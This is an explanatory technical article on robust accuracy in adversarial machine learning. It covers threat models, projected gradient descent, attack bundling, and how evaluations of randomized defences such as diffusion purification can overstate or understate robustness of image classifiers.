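# Upper bounds on robust accuracy: what they mean, how they are computed, and why stronger attacks lower them

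## Robust accuracy and the attacks used to estimate it

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier stays correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. The network computes a score for every label and predicts the one with the highest score.

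Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used to train it. Work on robustness mostly uses MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes). Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly.

A model can have high clean accuracy and be very easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice. The alteration is called the perturbation, written δ. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that tiny changes fool state-of-the-art image classifiers with high probability, including on images they had classified correctly before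 the change.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An attacker allowed to replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck would beat any classifier, so the attack's success would tell us nothing about how robust a particular classifier is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the robustness claim.

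Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. Some settings call for a narrower goal. For example, the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that the detector labels harmless.

A norm and a threshold define what the attacker can do. The norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the threshold ε is the largest size allowed. Under the most common norm, ℓ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the standard CIFAR-10 threshold of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues behind a public leaderboard of robust models, relies on thresholds small enough that the true label should stay the same, because "truck" would be the right answer if a perturbation really turned the cat into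 a truck.

The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that no defender can count on keeping the design of a defence secret.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.031 (8/255, rounded), against an attacker with full white-box access. The claim would be untestable if it omitted the norm, the threshold ε or the attacker's knowledge.

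Threat models of this kind are narrow, since real attackers have no reason to respect an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is a poor match for real threats, but defend it on the ground that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands these attacks may still fail under those conditions, so Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

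### The definition

Take N test images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. The true robust accuracy at threshold ε is

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm, and the indicator **1**[…] is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. The formula averages the indicator over all the images.

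The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the model already misclassifies also counts as incorrect for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, so one perturbation that causes an error is enough to rule it out. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to estimate robustness against an adversary, who chooses perturbations deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

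The formula also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Some defences add randomness when they classify, so the definition has to change for them. This is one reason Croce and colleagues keep them off their leaderboard.

### Why exact computation is out of reach

Robust accuracy can't be measured in practice by trying every allowed perturbation, because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. At a threshold of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, so a single test image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 candidate images, a count with nearly 3,800 digits.

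A cleverer method uses the structure of the network. Most image classifiers contain many ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which ReLUs pass their number through and which output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and standard software solves linear problems quickly. But with n ReLUs, an exact solver may have to check 2ⁿ of these linear problems in the worst case, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. For a very small network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems.

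Could some smarter algorithm avoid the explosion? Complexity theory strongly suggests not, at least not for every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class: a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all, and nobody has ever found one. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks, argued that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, by building logic out of ReLUs. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and compute

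$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This circuit outputs 1 if at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true and 0 if none is, so it computes the clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". A network can encode a logical formula made of n such clauses by using one circuit per clause and adding up the outputs. The total can reach n exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses. Finding an input that drives the network's output to n therefore means solving the formula, and this problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete.

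The original proof had gaps, including a failure to show that the guessed input can be written down in a reasonable amount of space. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even for networks with a single output number and one hidden layer, meaning one row of units between input and output.

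These results concern general properties of networks. For adversarial examples in particular, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether one exists within an ℓ∞ threshold of a given input is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, and that proving none exists is coNP-complete. One misclassified image within the threshold proves that an adversarial example exists, and anybody can verify it by running the classifier once. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof, in general, that none exists.

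The brute-force way to verify a ReLU network is to go through the regions of input space on which the network is linear, one by one. The number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10) appears in the exponent of this method's running time. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that for a fixed number of layers no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

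All of these are worst-case results. The proofs deliberately construct networks that are hard to check, and a network trained on photographs might be easier. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, again under a standard assumption, that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make exact checking easy in general, so the difficulty does not come only from precisely chosen weights. The paper explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check.

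The *Reluplex* experiments used a network for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs and only five input numbers. For one input, proving that no adversarial example existed took 6 seconds at the smallest threshold and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest. Solvers have improved since then, but Croce and colleagues still judged that exact methods do not scale to large enough models. An image test set also holds thousands of inputs, each of which needs its own proof.

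### Projected gradient descent

Researchers therefore search for adversarial examples instead of proving robustness. An attack is an algorithm that looks for an allowed perturbation that causes a misclassification. Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists, and heuristic otherwise. Nearly all attacks used in practice are heuristic, including the standard baseline, projected gradient descent (PGD).

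PGD uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing on an image. The loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and rises as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.) For one image x with correct label y, under an ℓ∞ threshold, PGD works as follows.

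1. Start with a perturbation δ inside the allowed set. The simplest version starts at zero, and many others start at a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly.
3. Keep only the signs of the entries. Raise every pixel value with a positive entry by a fixed step α, and lower every value with a negative entry by the same α.
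4. Project back into the allowed set. If the total change to some pixel value now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image. If the label is wrong, stop and record the image as broken. Otherwise return to step 2, until the number of rounds reaches a preset limit.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y)\big)$$

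where L is the loss, f here stands for the network's probabilities and not just its final label, and Π_ε is the projection.

If ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 and whose gradient entry stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Each step updates the other 3,071 values in the same way.

PGD can use only the signs of the gradient, ignoring which pixels matter most, because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. As long as the loss is roughly linear over one small step, the best move is to shift every value by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, which helps because the loss is not linear over the whole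 allowed set.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD took a median of three rounds to break an image on an undefended ImageNet classifier with ε = 4/255. On models trained to resist attacks, most of the images that break still do so early, but some take thousands of rounds, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The common recommendation is therefore a limit of at least 1,000 rounds. One such evaluation on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of training. Doldo and colleagues also noticed that PGD with a fixed step often enters a loop on images it cannot break. Once it returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it will repeat the same steps forever, so stopping there gives the same result with less computation.

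There is some evidence that PGD is good at finding high-loss points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose steadily, levelled off after a few iterations, and ended at nearly the same value from almost every starting point. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist. Their experiment could hardly have ruled this out, because it searched for such points using PGD itself.

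### What an evaluation returns

For each test image, the attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. If the search succeeds, the evaluator records the perturbation, and if it fails, the image counts as surviving. Images that the model misclassifies without a perturbation need no attack, and Doldo and colleagues, like many others, skip them. The reported robust accuracy is the number of surviving images divided by the number of all test images, including the skipped ones. Because the search can miss a perturbation that exists, this figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on the same images.

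Some papers give the attack success rate instead. If success counts only on images that the model classified correctly to begin with, the conversion is short. Let C be the number of correctly classified images out of N, and B the number of those that the attack breaks. Clean accuracy is C/N, the success rate is B/C, and C − B images survive. Then

$$\frac{C-B}{N} = \frac{C}{N}\left(1-\frac{B}{C}\right)$$

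or in words, robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

Take 1,000 images, of which the model gets 900 right when they are clean, and an attack that breaks 360 of those.

| Group of images | Number | In clean accuracy? | In reported robust accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | no | no |
| Right, then broken | 360 | yes | no |
| Right, and survived | 540 | yes | yes |

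If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack succeeds on 360 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90% and the attack's success rate is 40%. The reported robust accuracy is 540/1,000 = 54%, which is also 0.9 × 0.6. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 60%, which is six points too high because it leaves out the 100 inputs the model misclassified without an attack.

The formula works only for that way of counting, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly. Dividing the same 360 broken images by all 1,000 gives a success rate of 36%, which has to be subtracted from clean accuracy to get 54%. Counting the 100 images that were wrong from the start as successes too gives 46%, which has to be subtracted from 100% to get the same result. All three success rates describe the same attack on the same model.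 Reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side avoids the ambiguity. The tables in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) list both for every model, measured on the whole test set or, for ImageNet, on 1,000 images.

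## Why a failed attack proves nothing and a successful one proves something

When an attack succeeds, the perturbation it finds proves that the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image. A failed attack leaves nothing to check, and its output looks the same whether the image is robust or the search missed a perturbation that exists.

The upper bound follows by counting. For each test image i, let rᵢ be 1 if the image is truly robust and 0 if it isn't, and let sᵢ be 1 if the image survives the attack and 0 if it doesn't. An image that the attack breaks has sᵢ = 0 and rᵢ = 0. An image that survives has sᵢ = 1, while rᵢ could be either. So rᵢ is never larger than sᵢ, and averaging over all N images gives

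$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i = \text{reported robust accuracy}$$

The gap between reported and true robust accuracy is the share of images that survive the attack even though an adversarial example exists. In the earlier example, 540 of 1,000 images survived, so the reported robust accuracy was 54%. If the attack missed adversarial examples for 90 of those 540 images, the true figure is 45%, and if it missed them for all 540, the true figure is zero.

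The attacker can find the perturbation by any method, including gradients, guesswork or copying from an attack on another network, because the proof lies in the final check. A bad search can therefore make the reported robust accuracy too high, but never too low.

### An error that runs one way

An imperfect search for adversarial examples can make measured robust accuracy on a set of images too high, but never too low. If a model still classifies 54% of the images correctly under one attack and 47% of the same images under another, its true robust accuracy on them is at most 47%, so it would be a mistake to average the two figures to 50.5%. When clean or robust accuracy is used to predict accuracy on new images, it also has sampling error, which can go in either direction.

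The evaluator can often get below 47% without any new attack, because an image counts as an error if any one of the attacks succeeds on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. The evaluator takes whichever attack worked on each image, then computes the average. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with n images and n attacks, where each attack breaks a different image and no others. Each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, but the bundled error rate is 100%.

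A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness, depending on why it failed. Carlini and colleagues think the only reason to believe in a defence is that people have tried hard to break it, with attacks designed for it, and could not. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) studied ordinary networks, most of them undefended, and found that attacks often failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

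An attack can fail because the network is extremely confident in the correct label. The loss can then be so close to zero that the computer's limited precision ruins the gradient, leaving PGD without a useful direction. Lee and Chandrakasan avoided this by having the attack raise the score of the second most likely label. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered robust accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under the single-step attack FGSM.

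Another reason is that a gradient describes the network only at the current image. A perturbation switches some units on and others off, which the gradient does not account for. In one test, a perturbation of 8/255 changed which input was largest in about a fifth of the network's max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input.

Some attacks stop too early. A network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy after five rounds of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 rounds, the first network's accuracy had fallen below 0.1%, and its apparent advantage was gone.

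The counting argument relies on four assumptions: the perturbation is allowed, the attacked classifier is the one the claim is about, the label is correct, and the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. If any of these fails, the reported robust accuracy can fall below the true value.

### Whether the perturbation is allowed

A pixel value of 253 can rise by only 2 before it reaches the maximum of 255, even if the threshold is 8. But a neural network can still process a value of 261, because it does arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives. An attack that doesn't clip its results to the valid range can therefore appear to succeed with something that is not an image.

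Attacks usually work with fractional pixel values, so a successful perturbation may set a pixel to 121.37. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores this as 121, and rounding thousands of values this way can undo the attack. The unrounded attack still counts as a success if the threat model lets the attacker feed fractional values straight into the network. If the claim concerns image files, the evaluator has to round the image and run the classifier again.

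Rounding can also push a perturbation over the limit when the limit isn't a whole number of pixel steps. Some papers write the threshold as 0.031, which is 7.905 steps, so a change of 7.9 steps rounds up to 8 and slightly exceeds it. This can't happen with a threshold of exactly 8/255, which is 8 steps.

Confusing units causes larger errors. Many networks begin by normalising the image: they subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 after normalisation. An evaluator who applies the 8/255 limit after normalisation therefore lets the attacker change the real pixels by only 2/255. All the successes are still valid, so the reported number remains an upper bound, but a much looser one than readers will assume. An evaluator who instead applies 32/255 to the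 raw pixels gives the attacker four times the stated limit. Some of the successes then break that limit, so the number is no longer an upper bound on the robust accuracy the paper claims to measure.

The same goes for the choice of norm. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.5, an attack that stays within an ℓ∞ limit may be useful research, but it breaks the claim only if its perturbations also satisfy the ℓ2 limit.

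### Whether the attacked model is the one in the claim

Many defences preprocess the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or removing noise. The robustness claim then covers the preprocessing and the classifier together. An adversarial example for the classifier alone may stop working after preprocessing, so successful attacks on the classifier alone give no upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy.

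This restricts only the final check. During the search, an attacker may use an undefended copy, a different network or a simplified version of the defence. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a common technique for steps with no usable gradient. It runs the real defence forwards to get the prediction, but substitutes a simpler function for those steps when working backwards to get the gradient. The gradient is then inexact, which makes the search worse and the bound looser. The successes are still real, because the complete defence produced the wrong label.

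One of the defences that Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image looks. The defence takes 1,500 small, partly random steps to make the incoming image more plausible, then classifies the result. Its original evaluation, with BPDA, gave a robust accuracy of 54.90% on CIFAR-10, whereas Du and colleagues report 6.08%.

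The 6.08%, however, is for a new energy-based model that they trained with smoother units, which give the attack better gradients. When they re-evaluated the original model, they got 53.5%. The original may well be just as weak, since the new model has the same structure apart from those units, but 6.08% is not an upper bound on the original's robust accuracy. Running the successful images through the original defence would directly test whether it is as weak.

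### Whether the label is right

Robust accuracy compares the model's prediction with the recorded label, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the model also predicts "dog". An attack that changes the prediction to "cat" counts as a success, even though the new prediction is correct. The inequality still holds for the recorded labels. If 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, scoring against the correct ones would change true robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

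A perturbation can also change what the image shows, and with it the true label. Researchers usually defend small thresholds on the grounds that they prevent this, but large thresholds clearly allow it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a perturbation of half the pixel range can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that threshold. They also say that on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale already makes most images unrecognisable. The standard threshold of 8/255, about 0.03, seems safe by comparison.

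*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that it isn't always. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. The model got the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Three people and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions of those images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

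A perturbed image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the recorded label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

People also did worse overall than one might expect. If they correctly classified all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the perturbed test set would be 90.46%, which corresponds to about 64% on the 2,629 difficult images.

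These numbers are rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that the raters also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong, so the perturbations can't have caused every error. The images were designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

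73.71% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy as the formula defines it, because the formula uses the recorded label however much the attack has changed the image. But most people who care about robustness want to know how often the model is right while the object is still recognisable, and by that measure the model may deserve a higher score. Dropping the 727 invalid images gives 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. Counting all 727 as robust would give 80.98%, but that is generous, since some of them may have another adversarial example in which the object stays recognisable.

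### Classifiers that answer at random

A defence that adds fresh randomness to every classification can label the same input "cat" on one run and "truck" on the next. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences that clean images before a model classifies them, calls one random cleaning of an input a "draw".

With a random classifier, a single wrong answer shows only that wrong answers are possible. Let pᵢ(δ) be the probability that the classifier mislabels image i when the perturbation is δ. There are at least two sensible ways to define robust accuracy. The average version is the expected accuracy on one draw, after the attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image:

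$$\text{RA}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \big(1 - p_i(\delta)\big)$$

The worst-of-n version counts an image only if the classifier gets it right on all of n independent draws:

$$\text{RA}_{\text{worst of } n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \big(1 - p_i(\delta)\big)^n$$

An input that the classifier gets wrong in 10% of draws contributes 0.9 to the average version. The chance that the classifier gets it right in all of 20 draws is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A defender could also classify the input many times and take the majority answer, which would almost always be right.

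| Chance of an error on one draw | Right on one draw | Right on all 20 draws | Majority over very many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | right |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | right |
| 60% | 40% | almost never | wrong |

Each column suits a different situation. An attacker who can upload the same picture until a filter lets it through needs only one favourable random draw, and n is the number of attempts allowed. The average applies to an attacker with a single attempt. A majority vote is a different defence, which requires one run of the classifier per vote.

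Evaluators can confuse a randomized classifier's average accuracy with its accuracy against an attacker who gets many attempts. PGD stops at the first wrong label, and a randomized classifier makes a new random draw each round. Over 100 rounds, an image with a 1% chance of error on each draw has a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once, even if the perturbation has no effect. Counting that image as broken is reasonable if the attacker gets 100 attempts, but the resulting accuracy is far too low as an estimate of average accuracy.

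The remedy is to save the perturbed image and classify it again with fresh draws. Goodfellow similarly suggests choosing between attacks on a random model by picking the perturbed image that does best on average over many calls. The expected accuracy on the perturbed images is still an upper bound on the average version of robust accuracy, but averaging over a limited number of draws reintroduces error, so the measured accuracy can be above or below the expected accuracy.

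Randomness also makes the search harder, because the gradient changes from one draw to the next. The standard fix is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing the attack with the randomness fixed to a single value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty.

### The case of diffusion purification

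The best-known random defence is DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the incoming image to mask the adversarial perturbation but not the object. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image. A large part of DiffPure's appeal is that this classifier needs no retraining.

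The original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on a fixed random subset of 512 CIFAR-10 test images, at an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255. Computing the gradient was difficult because the cleaning takes dozens of steps, and the standard method keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory. The evaluation instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving an equation backwards and needs far less memory.

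Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave poor gradients, since its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the gradient fits in memory. They used 512 images and averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. It was 81.45% under BPDA and 63.60% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the usual standard for ordinary classifiers, but here it was weaker than PGD with surrogate gradients.

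*ADBM* (2024) criticized Lee and Kim's attack for still using approximate gradients, and an earlier attack with full gradients for using too few rounds or too few draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed the exact gradient of the whole process and also found DiffPure weaker than its original evaluation had suggested.

Du and colleagues also computed exact gradients, but scored the results more carefully. Their attack stores only the image at each cleaning step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images, saved the perturbed images, and classified each one with 50 fresh draws, averaging the classifier's scores. Robust accuracy was 42.75% with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step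 size, and 41.76% with plain PGD.

They also re-scored DiffAttack, an earlier attack on the same defence whose paper had reported 46.88% robust accuracy. With 50 fresh draws per image, the figure rose to 61.57%. Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful at the first wrong draw exaggerates its strength, and one would expect a rise of this size from correcting that. But the scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two figures must come from different samples: no whole number of images out of 510 gives 46.88%.

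| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradients | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | adjoint | as first reported | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | adjoint | mean of five runs | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | surrogate | mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack | approximate | as first reported | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, re-scored by Du and colleagues | approximate | average of 50 draws | 61.57% |
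| Du and colleagues, APGD | exact | one draw | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, APGD | exact | average of 50 draws | 42.75% |

Averaging over 50 draws instead of using one lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% under the exact-gradient attack, but raised it from 55.49% to 61.57% under DiffAttack. Averaging favours the more common answer, so an attack that pushes most draws of an image to the wrong label becomes nearly certain to succeed, while a weaker attack that fools only a minority of draws fails on that image. Averaging also changes the defence, so the single-draw accuracy is the one that applies to a user who cleans each image only once.

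A single draw is also noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw per image. With 50 draws, the range narrowed to 55.00–58.33%.

The ImageNet test used 100 images and a threshold of 4/255. With DiffPure, robust accuracy was 22% for one classifier, compared with 40.93% in the original evaluation, and 34% for another, compared with 44.39%. The samples are small, but the first gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

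Most of these evaluations measure some form of average accuracy. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will do better, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing each image once understates this risk. They also criticise EOT because different random draws may need different perturbations, and an averaged gradient may not work well for any of them. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent strength of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and faulty test procedures, and report that the defence collapses once the evaluation accounts for resubmission.

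Even within one experiment, measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of score. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a small-scale attack on a diffusion purifier, using 64 correctly classified images and 100 rounds of PGD. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the run and fell as low as 21.9%. The worst-case score was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images.

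## What makes one attack stronger than another

Fix a classifier, a set of test images and a threat model. Attack A is at least as strong as attack B if A breaks every image that B breaks. If S_A and S_B are the sets of images that the two attacks break, the condition is

$$S_B \subseteq S_A$$

Attack A is at least as strong as attack B if it breaks every image that B breaks. In that case, A's reported robust accuracy can't be higher than B's. But a lower robust accuracy doesn't prove that A is at least as strong as B. Suppose A breaks 400 of 1,000 images and B breaks 300, but A fails on 50 of the images B breaks. A gives the lower robust accuracy, but neither attack is at least as strong as the other, because each breaks images that the other misses.

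Some attacks are guaranteed to break every input that another attack breaks. A 200-round PGD run with a fixed step size begins with the same rounds as a 100-round run from the same starting point, so if both stop at the first wrong label, the longer run breaks every input that the shorter one breaks. Most pairs of attacks have no such guarantee. Carlini and colleagues note that every attack relies on assumptions about the model, so the best attack on one model may do much worse on another, and no attack is strongest on all models.

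Even on a single model, which attack is stronger can depend on how large a perturbation is allowed. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). At a threshold of 0.1, PGD from 10,000 random starting points left 67.6% of 500 images correctly classified, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, left 69.4%. At a threshold of 0.4, PGD left 14.6% and Carlini-Wagner left 9.2%.

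### Combining attacks image by image

Attack bundling, described earlier, counts an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose a model correctly classifies four clean images. Attack A breaks images 1 and 2, and attack B breaks image 3.

| Image | Survives A? | Survives B? | Survives both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
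| Reported robust accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The lowest single-attack score is 50%, while the bundled score is 25%.

Adding an attack in this way can never raise the reported number. Let sᵢᵃ be 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 if it doesn't. An image survives the whole collection only if it survives every attack, so its combined score is the minimum of its individual scores. A new attack adds one more number to each minimum, and a minimum can't rise when the list gets longer. The average over the images can't rise either. Nor can it fall below the true robust accuracy, because a truly robust image scores 1 on every attack. Altogether,

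$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}\, s_i^{a} \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{a}$$

The right-hand expression is the lowest single-attack score, and the middle one is the number Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting. They add that the two are often very close in practice.

Published totals aren't enough to work out the combined score. If 50% of the images survive A and 75% survive B, the combined score could be anything from 25% to 50%, depending on how many images both attacks break. Evaluators therefore need to keep the result for each image.

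The same logic applies to the long tables of attacks in many papers on defences. In Goodfellow's invented example, a model has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker would use the third, so the model would fail 99% of the time even though two of the three results look good.

Bundling assumes the attacker can try many attacks on an image and keep whichever works. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private. It's harder for someone who must act quickly on an image they haven't seen before, or whose account gets banned after a few suspicious attempts.

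### Why attacks miss adversarial examples

The simplest reason an attack is weak is that it runs for too few rounds. If PGD starts from the unmodified image with a step of 1/255, it needs at least eight rounds to change any pixel value by 8/255, so a five-round run cannot reach the edge of the allowed set. The best direction also changes along the way, and the attack needs more rounds to follow it. The remedy is to run the attack until extra rounds stop breaking more images. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 rounds, though in some cases researchers have needed a million. They also argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

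The step size also matters. With a tiny step, PGD climbs to the nearest peak of the loss and stays there, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere in the allowed set. With a large step, it jumps over peaks. If the step is 2ε, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient reaches or overshoots its limit, wherever it started, and the projection then puts it exactly on the limit. The attack therefore tests almost nothing but the corners of the allowed set. A sensible remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them as progress slows.

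An attack reaches only one peak from a given starting point, even with a well-chosen step. Random restarts run the attack again from other points, and Goodfellow treats n restarts as a bundle of n attacks. Suppose a random start has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to an adversarial example for some image. Ten starts will fail 99% of the time, but 10,000 will almost certainly find one.

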